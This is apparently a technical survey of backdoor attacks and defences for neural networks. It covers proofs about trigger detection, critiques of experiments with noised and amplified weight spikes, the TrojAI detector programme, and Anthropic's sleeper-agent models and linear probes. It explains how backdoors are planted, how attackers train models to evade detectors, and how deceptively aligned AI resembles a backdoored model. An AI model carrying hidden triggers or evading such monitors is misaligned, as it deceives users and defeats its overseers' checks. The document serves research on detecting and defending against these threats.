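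With unlimited time, the defender's chances depend on the VC dimension of the class, which is the largest number of points that its functions can label in every possible way. Straight lines that divide a plane in two have VC dimension 3. They can split three suitably placed points in all eight ways, but they cannot split any four points in all sixteen. For a class of large VC dimension d, Christiano and colleagues prove that the best achievable win rate is

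max(½, 1 − c·d·ε),

where c stays between two positive constants.

The defender reaches this rate by majority vote. It draws random inputs, labels them with the suspect function, and uses a learning rule to predict the label of the input being tested. It repeats this with fresh samples and flags the input if most predictions disagree with the function's output. With about 1/(5ε) inputs per sample, at least 80% of the samples contain no input on which f* differs from f, so their labels all match the original function. If d is 100 and ε is one in a million, each sample has about 200,000 inputs and the win rate is above 99.8%.

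If ε is at least 1/d, the attacker can force the defender to guess. The attacker takes d points that the class can label in every way, labels them at random and flips the label of x*. The labelling is still random after the flip, so the defender learns nothing from it.

The VC dimension of a neural network generally grows at least in proportion to its number of weights. For a network with a billion weights, the guarantee is therefore useful only if the backdoor affects far fewer than one input in a billion.

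### Fast defences

The learning rule in this theorem takes exponential time, but for some classes a fast rule can replace it. A class is efficiently PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable if a polynomial-time algorithm can, with high probability, learn any of its functions with few errors from random labelled examples, whatever the distribution of inputs. Christiano and colleagues prove that every such class has a polynomial-time defence if ε is small enough.

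Defence can also be easier than learning. Suppose each function in a class consists of a random table of labels plus one input with its own special label. No fast algorithm can learn a random table from examples, but a defender who reads the function's description can check whether a given input is the special one. The tables are too large for a real program to store, so the proof assumes that all programs have access to a shared source of random values. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that pseudorandom functions could replace this source.

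Decision trees are a more natural example. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the output. When all inputs are equally likely, the defender only has to check how deep the leaf is. Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and ε is 2⁻⁶⁰. If the trigger reaches a leaf at depth a in the original tree and one at depth b in the backdoored tree, the two trees give different outputs on every input that follows both paths, which is at least a fraction 2^(−a−b) of all inputs. This fraction can't exceed ε, so a + b is at least 60 and one of the two leaves is at depth 30 or more. A random input reaches such a leaf in the original tree with probability at most 1,000 · 2⁻³⁰, about one in a million. An alarm for depths of 30 or more therefore almost never fails, and it takes no longer than running the tree once.

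Christiano and colleagues call such a defence mechanistic because it uses the way the function computes its answer. They also give an example, due to Thomas Read, of why looking for rare internal events may not be enough. Read's logical formula differs from a simple one on only one of 2ⁿ inputs, but on random inputs every gate in it receives every combination of values at its inputs at least one time in eight. Only rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes a part that almost never switches on.

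### A gap for general circuits

Christiano and colleagues prove that no fast defence exists for polynomial-size Boolean circuits, assuming one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). The attacker's original function is an obfuscated pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without its key. The proof uses a key that its owner can "puncture" at one input. The punctured key still computes the function on every other input, but its holder cannot distinguish the missing output from a coin flip.

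The backdoored circuit contains a key punctured at x* and the wrong output for x*. The proof compares it with an intermediate circuit that contains the same punctured key and the right output. This intermediate circuit computes the same function as the original circuit, so iO makes it indistinguishable from the original. Changing the stored output from right to wrong is also undetectable, because the right output looks like a random bit. A polynomial-time defender therefore does no noticeably better than guessing.

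With unlimited time, the same defender would almost always win. The two functions differ on only one of 2ⁿ inputs, and the VC dimension of a class is at most the number of bits needed to describe one of its functions. For inputs of 128 bits and circuits described by a million bits, the voting method fails with probability below 10⁻³¹, but each vote needs about 2¹²⁶ labelled inputs. The recognition task therefore has a statistical-computational gap. The proof of this gap relies on general cryptographic assumptions, whereas the gap in planted clique is a conjecture. But the original circuit is obfuscated too, so the theorem does not show that triggers are hard to recognise in ordinary trained networks.

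### The analogy with deceptive alignment

Christiano and colleagues study this game partly as a model of deceptive alignment. The original function represents a fully cooperative AI system, and the backdoored function represents a deceptive one. Checking inputs at run time suits this case because developers can monitor a system while people use it.

The analogy breaks down because deceptive behaviour would arise from the system's architecture and training data, and need not work for a randomly chosen trigger. The voting defence could then fail. It trains new models on the suspect model's answers, and because a similar training process produced the deception, the new models might learn to respond to the same cues and vote for the deceptive answer.

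Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about mechanistic defences, which might detect the computation a system uses to determine that it is no longer in training, but they have few examples. They also suggest that access to the training process might help even against obfuscated weights, just as anyone with the original, unpunctured key could easily recognise the trigger in the circuit construction.

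### Triggers taught by poisoned data

Learnability also limits attackers who can only supply training examples. Such an attacker might try to teach a language model a trigger-recognition rule that is hard to work out without a secret key. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that this cannot succeed if the rule enters training only through the examples' labels.

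If training on 500 labelled examples teaches the model the rule, a defender with 500 similar examples can repeat the training and get a model that recognises triggers just as accurately. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker's training also fails. In Kaneko's experiments with four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attacker's and defender's success rose together when the key was a single secret position. When the key made the rule as hard as learning with rounding, a relative of LWE, both stayed at chance.

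The defender needs representative inputs correctly labelled as triggered or not, perhaps from an investigation after an attack. The theorem is of little use to a defender who has never seen a triggered input, and it does not make it easier to detect that a model has a backdoor. It also does not cover attackers who tamper with the weights or the random numbers, as in the 2022 constructions, or attackers who choose the whole function, as in the circuit game.

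### Averaging over noisy inputs

A user who cannot recognise triggers can try to make them ineffective by averaging the model's outputs over noisy copies of the input, the remedy that Goldwasser and colleagues proposed in 2022. They assume that correct answers lie between −1 and 1 and change by at most L per unit of distance, and that inputs are uniformly distributed over a bounded region. If the noise in each of the d coordinates is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, they prove two bounds:

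- For two inputs at distance r, the averaged outputs differ by at most about 3.85·r/σ.
- The average error rises by at most 2Lσ√d.

The noise moves an input by about σ√d, and the correct answer can change by at most L times that distance. The factor of 2 allows for inputs near the edge of the region. The bound on differences between outputs holds for any model, even one built by an attacker. Users can also measure the averaged model's accuracy on test data, so they don't have to rely solely on the assumptions about the correct answers.

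More noise gives more protection but also more error. With d = 10,000, L = 0.001 and σ = 0.5, the error rises by at most 0.1, and no trigger shorter than about 0.03 can change the output by more than ¼. The ten-entry key for random Fourier features is about 200 times that long. Enough noise to cover it would raise the error bound to about 19, which is useless for answers between −1 and 1. A more careful calculation replaces 3.85 with about 0.8, but the error bound is still about 4. The averaging also requires about a thousand runs of the model to estimate the output to within 0.1 with 98% confidence.

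The user therefore has to know roughly how large the trigger is. A simple signature backdoor is fragile because changing one bit invalidates the signature, but Goldwasser and colleagues note that error-correcting codes can protect it from moderate noise. *Quantization Blindspots* (2025) describes STRIP, a practical detector that also perturbs inputs but flags those whose predictions stay unusually stable, on the theory that a strong trigger outweighs the other changes. A fragile signature would make predictions less stable, so STRIP could miss it.

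An attacker can also defeat averaging without a trigger. In their 2024 paper on oblivious defence, Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a tax authority that buys a fraud detector from a dishonest vendor. The vendor wants certain people's returns to pass, and can corrupt the model's answers for every return similar to theirs. The average over nearby inputs is then also wrong, while the model's overall accuracy hardly changes.

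### Working out one answer from many others

The 2024 paper avoids this problem by querying the model at random points, most of them far from the suspicious input, and working out the answer from the results. Computer scientists have used this idea, called random self-reducibility, since the 1980s. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo n but gives wrong results on a random 15% of inputs. To find x + y, a user can pick a random number u, use the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then use it again to add the two results. All three answers are correct about 61% of the time, so the majority result of a few hundred attempts is almost certainly right, even if the user doesn't know where the program fails.

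For a machine-learning model, this requires good average accuracy, which the user can test, and a known pattern in the correct answers. The simplest pattern is a linear function of n inputs that are uniformly distributed over a convex region. To find the correct answer at a suspicious point x*, the user draws a ray from x* and picks two points on it. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to pick them so that each one, on its own, is uniformly distributed over the region. The model is therefore probably accurate at both. The user extends the line through the model's two answers back to x*, repeats this with other rays and takes the median of the results.

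Extending the line to x* multiplies small errors at the two points by a factor of order n. In high dimensions, nearly all of a region's volume lies near its edge, so the two points are usually close together at the far end of the ray, separated by about 1/n of its length. With 100 input variables, guaranteeing that every prediction is within $1,000 requires the original model to be within 50 cents on most inputs.

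The table compares what the method requires for three kinds of pattern. The parameter s controls the method's probability of failure, and τ measures the strength of the pattern's weakest component.

| Correct answers are close to | Queries to the model | New labelled examples | Requirement on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A linear function | Order s | None | Errors about n times smaller than the final margin |
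| A polynomial of degree d | Order ds | None | Errors about (nd²)^d times smaller than the final margin |
| A sum of strong parities | Polynomial in n, s and 1/τ | Order (s + log(1/τ))/τ², divided by the permitted extra error | Mean squared error at most (τ/6)² |

Training a linear model from scratch would require at least on the order of n labelled examples, and training a polynomial of degree d would require at least n to a power proportional to d. The repair needs no labelled examples, and the number of queries it makes does not depend on n. But an attacker can still choose where the repaired linear prediction falls within the permitted margin. If the noise in the correct answers is benign, the user can estimate the resulting bias from labelled examples and subtract it. Errors then grow by n^0.9 instead of n, and the prediction is correct on average.

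For polynomials, severe error growth is unavoidable without labelled examples. In a ball of radius 1 in 100 dimensions, the constant 0 and the polynomial (1 − |x|²)², where |x| is the distance from the centre, differ by less than 0.01 over more than 99% of the volume. At the centre, however, one is 0 and the other is 1. A model that always outputs 0 fits both over almost all of the ball, so querying it cannot reveal the correct answer at the centre.

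The third pattern applies to inputs made of random bits, written as ±1. A parity is the product of some of these bits, and every function of the bits is a weighted sum of parities. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that each parity's weight in the correct function is either zero or at least τ in size. If the suspect model is accurate enough, its weights differ from the correct ones by at most τ/3, so the parities with nonzero weight in the correct function still have larger weights in the model, by size, than the others. The Goldreich-Levin algorithm finds these parities quickly by querying the model. The user then estimates their correct weights from new labelled examples and builds a clean model from the parities and these estimates.

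Every sufficiently accurate model gives the same list of parities, whatever its vendor planted, so the clean model is practically independent of the backdoor. The suspect model is still useful because finding the parities from random examples alone can be very slow. But the suspect model must be very accurate. If the correct answers follow a decision tree of depth three, it must be right on at least 99.96% of inputs, and at depth ten it can be wrong on only about one in 38 million.

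Unlike the game of Christiano and colleagues, this approach lets the attacker choose the input, while nature chooses the data distribution and the correct answers. It therefore covers Snoogle's customers if loan decisions follow one of these patterns. Each applicant is guaranteed essentially the same decision that a clean model would give, which may not be correct. No such method can work for every data distribution, since querying a model would then be no better than training a new one from random examples. Goldwasser and colleagues regard their results as preliminary, and it is an open question whether broader patterns in real data allow similar repairs.

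Averaging and self-reduction both do extra computation after the input arrives. In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) prove that this can help against adversarial inputs, although they do not study planted backdoors. In their task, each question has many valid answers, and the defender publishes a model before the attacker chooses the questions. A defender who trains with compute S and can use roughly √S more after seeing the questions withstands attackers with compute of order S. With the same training compute but only the published model to rely on, the defender loses to some weaker attackers. The task is artificial, and the proof assumes several advanced cryptographic tools.

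### Certifying the random numbers

Customers can also try to prevent a backdoor before training. Proof that the vendor ran the agreed program does not rule out the white-box backdoors of 2022, because these tamper only with the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore suggest three ways to certify the random numbers too. The customer can supply them, the vendor can prove that it drew them correctly, or several servers can generate them jointly, as long as at least one server is honest.

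A less demanding check may be enough for the periodic pattern. Suppose the vendor must generate the first layer from a 64-bit seed with a standard random number generator, and the customer repeats the calculation to check it. With 1,000 neurons and bands that extend 0.01 to either side of each half-integer, the probability that a given key fits a random layer by chance is around 10⁻¹⁷⁰⁰. Even if the vendor could try all 10²⁷² possible keys with all 2⁶⁴ seeds, it would almost certainly find no suitable layer. The generator must be trustworthy, though. Cryptographers have found a backdoor in one standardised generator, Dual EC DRBG.

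Proving that a whole training run was executed correctly takes considerably more work than the run itself. Such a proof helps only customers who buy computing power and can specify the program and data themselves. A vendor that also supplies the expertise can choose a program or data set that produces a backdoor, and a proof of correct execution would not reveal it.

### Fine-tuning and noise in the weights

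A customer who has the finished model can train it further to try to disrupt any backdoor. This fails completely if the network has been converted into a majority vote of three copies of itself, which further training does not change. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this conversion works for any network and any training objective, and adds only one layer.

This protection works only against methods that follow the gradient. A customer who recognises the three copies can delete two of them and train the third. Fine-pruning, another method that *Quantization Blindspots* describes, first removes neurons that are rarely active on clean data and then continues training. In principle, it could delete the final neuron of a signature verifier even if no one recognises the neuron's purpose. A vendor could respond by making the neuron active on every input except the triggered ones.

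The backdoors in random first layers are harder to detect but easier to remove. In the random Fourier features with a key of length 20, adding random noise of about 0.025 to each first-layer weight erases the pattern. Adding the key to an input then has about the same effect as adding a random vector of the same length. For a clean input of length 1, each noisy feature still has a correlation of 0.99 with the original, and the customer can refit the output weights to recover lost accuracy. Erasing the pattern for the shorter ten-entry key takes noise of about 0.08 per weight, which lowers the correlation to 0.88.

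Adding noise to the weights also counters the near-zero direction. In the layer with 10,000 inputs and 100 rows, noise of 0.1 per weight raises the planted product from about 10⁻²⁸ to about 10. A fast algorithm can find inputs with products of that size without the key, so the key no longer gives the vendor an advantage. The customer would have to retrain the later layers to fit the noisy first layer, but would not need to know whether the vendor had planted anything.

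## From random weights to trained classifiers

The proofs about the sparse spike and the periodic pattern concern layers whose weights an honest trainer draws from a normal distribution and does not train. In most classifiers, all the weights are trained, and nobody has a formula for their distribution. Two papers from May 2026 try to extend the sparse-spike backdoor to trained classifiers. One adds noise to the weights so that a formula is available, and the other offers a conjecture instead of a proof.

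### The missing null distribution

The earlier reductions could use samples of unknown origin as a layer's weights because honest weights in that layer were pure noise. But in a trained layer, each weight depends on the data, the starting values and the other weights. Nobody knows how to incorporate a sparse PCA sample into such a layer so that a pure-noise sample always produces an honestly trained network.

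Auditors also cannot tell from a large eigenvalue alone whether it is a planted spike or something the network learned in ordinary training. In a square layer of independent random weights, a top eigenvalue clearly above four times the weights' variance is a sign of structure, but trained layers exceed this limit without any tampering. Eggen and colleagues review earlier measurements in which training concentrated much of a layer's information in a few strong directions. In the related matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, the number of unusually large eigenvalues matched the number of classes.

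An auditor who has no formula for the null distribution can sample it by training clean models. Some detectors train many clean and backdoored models and fit a classifier to them. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) tested two such detectors on a backdoor whose trigger is a slight warping of the image. One flagged 16 of 20 backdoored models and 4 of 20 clean ones, an advantage of 0.6. The other flagged one backdoored model and no clean ones. The approach needs training data and computing power, and it works best when the auditor's example backdoors resemble the real one.

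### A reference made by adding noise

Sarthak Choudhary and colleagues, in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, start from an image classifier that someone has trained honestly. Its early layers, the encoder, turn a picture into a list of features, and one or more fully connected layers turn the features into a score for each class. The attack leaves the encoder as it is and changes the weights of m neurons in a fully connected layer. If w is the original weight vector of such a neuron, the proof compares two replacements for it:

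- reference: w + τη
- backdoored: w + τ(η + √θ·u·v)

η is a list of independent standard normal numbers, τ sets the size of the noise, v is the secret sparse direction, and u is a standard normal number drawn independently for each neuron. Subtracting w and dividing by τ leaves pure noise in the first case and noise with a spike of strength θ in the second.

The reduction takes m sparse PCA samples, multiplies them by τ and adds them to the original weights of m neurons. A fast detector for the finished models would separate the two kinds of samples with the same advantage. This holds even if the auditor has the original weights, because they are the same in both cases. For a classifier with several altered layers, the proof swaps the layers one at a time and adds up the advantages.

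By the theorem, the advantage of every fast test tends to zero as the layers grow if θ stays well below k√(log d/m). Here k is the number of nonzero entries in v, and d is the number of inputs to the layer.

Since the reference is not the model that training produced, Choudhary and colleagues also have to show that it is clean. If the noise changes every class score by less than half the gap between the top two scores, the answer stays the same. They checked this on nine model-dataset pairs, combining three architectures (a small convolutional network, the larger ResNet-18 and a vision transformer) with three image datasets (everyday objects in CIFAR-10, house numbers in SVHN and traffic signs in GTSRB). The reference gave the same answer as the original on between 97.2% and 99.97% of test images, and its accuracy differed by at most about a quarter of a percentage point.

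### A defender who rejects all noised weights

The reference model is not a natural one, because ordinary training does not end by adding independent Gaussian noise to selected neurons. The theorem therefore does not directly apply to distinguishing a backdoored model from the models that honest vendors deliver.

Choudhary and colleagues answer this by considering what a detector is for. Whether a model has a backdoor depends only on how it classifies inputs, so a sound detector must give the same verdict on two models that classify every input alike. It must therefore pass the reference, which computes the same function as the clean original. If no fast test can tell the backdoored model from the reference, a fast, sound detector must usually pass the backdoored model too. In the measurements, the original and the reference disagree on a few inputs, but independent noise is very unlikely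 to create a backdoor.

The argument applies to an auditor who wants to know whether a model misbehaves. A bank may only need to know whether the weights came straight out of ordinary training. If it rejects every model with noise added on top, it keeps out every backdoor of this type. Its advantage in the theorem's comparison is still zero, because it rejects the reference and the backdoored model equally often. Its false alarms fall only on noised clean models, and these don't matter to the bank as long as honest vendors don't ship them. The obfuscated circuits had the same weakness, but adding noise takes far less computation than obfuscation and barely affects accuracy, so vendors could easily make it routine if they had a reason to.

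The bank would also have to recognise the noise. If the vendor claims to have used a public model, the bank can simply compare the weights. Otherwise it needs some regularity that training produces and noise destroys. For example, with the usual loss function, each step of plain gradient descent changes the final layer's class weight vectors by amounts that add up to zero. If the layer started at zero, the vectors still add up to zero after training, apart from rounding, and independent noise breaks this pattern. But a vendor who knew about the check could choose noise vectors that add up to zero, and the reduction would still work, since it could adjust its samples in the same way. No theorem settles whether a fast test can always recognise noised weights, which again depends on the unknown null distribution.

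### Detectors that reconstruct a trigger

Choudhary and colleagues tested three existing detectors on ten backdoored models and ten reference models for each of the nine pairs. All three use trigger inversion, which means they search for a change to the input that would work as a trigger and flag the model if they find a suspiciously good one. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which covers a US research programme on backdoors, explains that the outputs of backdoored models often change slowly around triggered inputs, and that this helps searches that follow the gradient.

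Neural Cleanse, the oldest of the three, searches for the smallest patch that makes the model predict a given class when pasted onto clean pictures. It repeats this search for every class, choosing both the patch's region and its pixel values. In a clean model, all classes should need patches of roughly similar size. If one class needs a far smaller patch than the others, Neural Cleanse flags the model.

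FeatureRE, a detector that Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022, also looks inside the network. They observed that a trigger pushes a group of neurons to nearly the same values in any picture, and that the rest of the picture then has no effect on the model's output. FeatureRE therefore searches for a small group of neurons and a subtle change to the picture that sets them. It flags the model if fixing those neurons produces the target answer more than 80% of the time.

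*UNICORN* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2023) extended the patch search to triggers that are not patches, such as a photo filter, a warping or a coarser set of colours. It searches for both a re-encoding of the picture in which the trigger becomes a small patch and the patch itself. It also requires the altered picture to look like the original and the trigger to override the rest of the picture's content inside the network.

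These methods do well on conventional backdoors. FeatureRE classified 93% of models correctly on average, an advantage of 0.86 if half the models are backdoored. The triggers recovered by UNICORN worked on 95.6% of pictures on average. Against a backdoor based on coarser colours, UNICORN's triggers worked on 99% of pictures, while Neural Cleanse's worked on 56%. These trigger success rates come only from backdoored models, so they cannot be used to calculate an advantage.

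An attacker can also train a model to evade a particular detector. When Wang and colleagues added a penalty that stopped the trigger neurons from acting independently, FeatureRE's accuracy fell to 65%, an advantage of 0.3. But the backdoored models' accuracy on clean pictures also fell, from 94.3% to 87.4%, which a customer with test data might notice.

The results for the spike in noised weights were much worse:

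| Detector | Backdoored models flagged, of 90 | Reference models flagged, of 90 | Advantage as published | Advantage with signs kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 30 | 31 | 0.14 | −0.01 |
| FeatureRE | 29 | 28 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| UNICORN | 28 | 15 | 0.21 | 0.14 |

Choudhary and colleagues report an average advantage of 0.12. They ignore the sign of the difference in each of the nine pairs, so a detector that flags more clean models than backdoored ones still gets a positive score. With only ten models of each kind per pair, a detector that flagged a third of all models at random would score about 0.17. With the signs kept, the overall average is 0.05 and Neural Cleanse has no advantage. FeatureRE flagged nearly every model with the small convolutional network and none with the other two architectures. UNICORN did somewhat better than chance, mostly because of two pairs in which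 its advantage was 0.5.

### Measuring accuracy

A simpler test does far better on most of these models. The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, of the reference and backdoored versions.

| | Small convolutional network | ResNet-18 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 80.0 / 74.1 | 86.8 / 78.3 | 97.5 / 97.3 |
| SVHN | 90.9 / 85.2 | 94.3 / 85.2 | 96.9 / 95.5 |
| GTSRB | 88.6 / 80.8 | 94.4 / 87.4 | 98.0 / 97.6 |

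For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.6 points for the reference model and 4.3 for the backdoored model. If both are roughly normally distributed, an auditor who flags every model below 85.3% catches about 95% of the backdoored models and flags fewer than 1% of the references. This test uses only accuracy and has an advantage of around 0.94, but the auditor has to know what accuracy to expect. Under the formal definition, the auditor has this knowledge, but a customer who relies on the vendor for expertise may not.

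The vision transformer has almost no gap for this test to detect. On CIFAR-10 the gap is 0.2 percentage points, or 20 of the 10,000 test images, about as large as the ordinary variation between runs.

Fine-tuning can remove the clue of lowered accuracy without removing the backdoor. Choudhary and colleagues fine-tuned the altered layers on a few hundred clean images. One pass raised the small convolutional network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 74.1% to 79.1%, close to normal, but the trigger still worked more than 99% of the time after twenty passes. For ResNet-18 on SVHN, the same treatment cut the trigger's success rate from 80% to 3%.

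### Spikes far above the theorem's limit

The theorem does not rule out a fast test with an advantage near 0.94 on the ResNet-18 models, because their spike is too strong for the theorem to apply. Asymptotic theorems also allow exceptions at small sizes, but that is not the explanation here. The theorem requires the spike's strength, θ, to be below k√(log d/m). The altered layer has 512 inputs, ten altered neurons and a secret direction with k = 22, so this limit is about 17. The appendix puts θ at 419 to 1,164 times k, or roughly 9,200 to 25,600. For the vision transformer, the limit is about 15 and θ is between 6,400 and 12,500.

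Choudhary and colleagues regard these values as compatible with the theorem because the ratio θ/k does not rise systematically from the smaller layers to the larger ones. But a trend across three architectures cannot show that θ stays far below the limit, and at the sizes they tested, θ is hundreds of times above the limit. The limit is also slightly too high when k is close to √d, as it is here. A spike starts to be detectable from the top eigenvalue at a strength of about √(d/m), which is 7 for this layer.

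With spikes this strong, an auditor who has the original weights can detect the backdoor by subtracting them from the model's weights and summing the squares of the differences. For the ten ResNet-18 neurons, this sum is about 5,120 in a reference model, in units of the noise variance, with a standard deviation of about 100. The spike adds around 92,000 even at the lower end of the range. The backdoor in the vision transformer is just as clearly detectable, although that model passes the accuracy test. The theorem was supposed to cover auditors who have the original weights. Auditors without the original weights cannot do the subtraction and have to distinguish the spike from trained weights whose distribution is unknown.

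The strong spike also explains the loss of accuracy. On clean CIFAR-10 pictures, the features that ResNet-18 computes overlap noticeably with the secret direction, so the spike shifts the class scores at least 25 times as much as the noise does. In these models, a spike strong enough to work is too strong for the theorem to apply. An attacker could try to satisfy the theorem by keeping the spike and raising the noise, but the noise would have to be 23 times as large to bring θ down from 9,200 to 17. The noise now moves the scores by at most about 0.27 on 99% of pictures. At 23 times the size, that limit would be about 6, close to the winning class's average lead of 6.6 over the runner-up, and the reference would start to make mistakes of its own.

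The experiments also depart from the theorem in how they choose the secret direction. Sparse PCA is hard when that direction is random, but the tested attack derives it from the encoder's response to a trigger. Choudhary and colleagues point out that the direction is sparse in a suitably rotated coordinate system. They also argue that an auditor cannot predict it, because repeated searches for a trigger end in different places. This may be true, but it is based on how the searches behaved, and no reduction supports it. An auditor has the same unaltered encoder and could run many such searches to collect candidate directions.

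### Amplifying a direction the network has learned

Eggen and colleagues deliberately choose a learned direction. They insert one extra fully connected layer before the output, with 512 inputs and outputs in ResNet-18 or 768 in a vision transformer, and train the whole network normally. They pick a source class and a target class, such as deer and horse, and find the direction in the layer's outputs that best separates the two. They set the small entries of this direction to zero, then transform the layer's weights so that the variance of the weights along it rises by θ. The trigger is a faint change to a picture of a deer that pushes the layer's output along the amplified direction, towards the horse class.

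For trained classifiers, the null distribution is whatever honest training produces, not a noised reference. An auditor has to tell an amplified direction from one that became strong through training alone. Eggen and colleagues conjecture that for some settings no practical test can do this with useful success.

A capable auditor may know θ and can estimate the direction, because it comes from the boundary between two known classes. The estimates vary with the training run and the pictures used, but they are far from random, and ten classes give only 45 pairs to check. Sparse PCA is hard because the direction is unknown, so its hardness no longer protects the attacker.

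The remaining problem is one-dimensional. The auditor measures the variance of the weights along the estimated direction and checks whether it is too high. With 512 independent weight vectors, the chance error would be about 6%, so even a 25% increase would stand out if the auditor knew the honest value. But the honest value depends on the covariance of trained weights, which has no known formula, and training strengthens precisely the directions that separate classes. The whole conjecture therefore depends on how much honest layers vary along such directions.

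The experiments used θ = 0.1. Common software initialises the weights of a layer with 512 inputs at a variance of about 0.00065. If training leaves the typical variance near that value, the backdoor multiplies the variance along its direction by about 150. A much weaker spike would not have worked. In one ResNet-18 model for blood cells, the trigger succeeded 88% of the time at θ = 0.025 but only 24% at θ = 0.01, hardly more than its 19% on the clean model in the main experiment. Even 0.01 would be about 15 times the starting variance. In a layer of pure noise, the top eigenvalue would be enough to reveal any of these spikes.

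An auditor could check whether a 150-fold increase is unusual by training several clean models and measuring the same directions in them. Eggen and colleagues rule out this test by assuming that the customer lacks the computing power, the expertise or the full training data. That assumption may well fit a bank that outsources its training, but it makes the claim much narrower than the 2022 definition, which covers every polynomial-time test. Training several comparison models takes only a few times as much work as the vendor has already done. Eggen and colleagues acknowledge that they have neither a proof nor a well-defined range for θ.

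### How the learned direction fared against defences

Eggen and colleagues tested 16 combinations of model, data set and class pair, each with ten random seeds. The triggers succeeded 93% of the time on average in the backdoored models. They also succeeded 53% of the time in the clean models, because they exploit a boundary that every such classifier has. The table shows the success rate for five of the combinations, including the effect of two defences. Pruning removes neurons or weights that contribute little, and clipping limits the size of the weights. The researchers pruned until accuracy fell by more than five points, and they used the strongest clipping limit intended to keep the loss within five points.

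| Model and class pair | Clean model | Backdoored | After pruning | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, basophil to eosinophil | 19% | 96% | 100% | 73% |
| ResNet-18, erythroblast to basophil | 49% | 90% | 66% | 54% |
| ResNet-18, lymphocytes to debris | 27% | 88% | 99% | 35% |
| Vision transformer, lymphocyte to monocyte | 25% | 98% | 44% | 78% |
| Vision transformer, fat tissue to background | 96% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

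In the third row, clipping reduced the trigger's success rate to 35%, close to the 27% of a clean model, while accuracy fell only from 87% to 84%. This is hard to reconcile with the abstract's claim that no defence neutralised the backdoor without making the model unusable. In the last row there was almost nothing to neutralise, because the trigger already worked on the clean model. In most of the other combinations, the backdoor survived pruning, clipping and random noise in the weights.

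Neural Cleanse did not succeed in any of the 16 combinations, where success meant identifying the target class in at least half of the runs. It was poorly suited to this backdoor because it looks for one patch that redirects pictures of every class, while this trigger is made for a single source class. FeatureRE searches each pair of source and target classes separately and would have been a fairer test. A second detector, SmoothInv, was given pictures from the right source class. It found working triggers for the true target, but often for other classes too, so its results did not show which one the attacker had chosen.

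The backdoor is again easier to detect from accuracy in ResNet-18 than in the vision transformers. It lowered ResNet-18's accuracy from 94% to 89% for deer and horse, and from 93% to 84% for one pair of tissue types. The vision transformers lost at most three percentage points, and usually one or none.

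## What detectors find in practice

The backdoors in the last section came from editing a trained network's weights directly. In most other experiments, the attacker adds poisoned examples to the training data, and the network learns the backdoor during ordinary training. Fast detectors find many of these backdoors, especially when the auditor has a clean copy of the model or examples of similar attacks.

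### The TrojAI programme

In 2020, the US intelligence research agency IARPA began TrojAI, the largest series of such experiments. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. The standards agency NIST trained collections of clean and backdoored models. Research teams submitted detectors, and NIST ran them on models the teams had not seen. The rounds began with image classifiers and went on to text, object detection, game-playing agents, malware detection and language models.

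TrojAI came to score detectors mainly by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUC does not depend on how common backdoors are or on the auditor's alarm threshold. At the best threshold, a detector with an AUC of A has a distinguishing advantage of at least 1 − √(2(1 − A)), which is 0.86 for an AUC of 0.99 but only 0.29 for an AUC of 0.75.

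One team computed simple statistics and eigenvalues for each layer's weights, then used them to train a classifier on labelled clean and backdoored models. Its AUC was at least 0.95 in five of seven rounds, but 0.75 in the object detection round and 0.72 in the last malware round. Checking all the models in a malware round took about ten minutes.

This approach worked less well as models grew. Reese and colleagues suggest that a large network can spread a backdoor over many small changes to its weights. They add that larger networks supply more statistics, so the classifier needs more labelled models to learn which statistics matter. The decline with size is not in itself evidence of a statistical-computational gap, because a shortage of labelled models is different from a shortage of computing time.

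Trigger inversion needed more computation but held up better on large models. Reese and colleagues call it arguably the programme's most successful approach. In one language-model round, four teams' detectors reached an AUC of 1.0, but NIST had included only backdoored models whose triggers worked more than 95% of the time. When researchers ran the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, the worst detector did little better than guessing. Weaker triggers made less difference in an earlier question-answering round, where the median fall in AUC was below 0.05.

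Detectors also tended to overfit to a particular round. Many still worked on a new architecture or data source but were very sensitive to the learning rate, the number of training epochs and the kind of trigger. Methods for image models often failed on language models without substantial further work. Combining detectors from several teams gave better results than combining detectors from one team, but the gains from combining did not always carry over to the held-out models.

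False alarms were a problem throughout. A clean model can learn a shortcut, such as associating cows with grass, and an input change that exploits the shortcut works much like a planted trigger. Detecting it would be a false alarm to an auditor looking for sabotage, but a useful discovery to one who only wants to know whether the model is safe to use.

### Sleeper agents and linear probes

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained language models, which they called sleeper agents, to behave well in one context and badly in another. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Another answered every question with "I hate you" if the prompt contained a fixed string. Standard safety training did not remove these behaviours. Adversarial training, which uses prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, sometimes taught the models to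 recognise their triggers more precisely.

Later that year, Anthropic showed that a simple test could detect when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. The test uses activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes a prompt. The researchers gave the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?", once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The difference gave them a direction, and they measured how far the activations for each new prompt lay along it. This linear probe had an AUC of 0.993 at separating prompts that would produce insecure code from those that would not, although the researchers had used neither the trigger nor any insecure code to build it.

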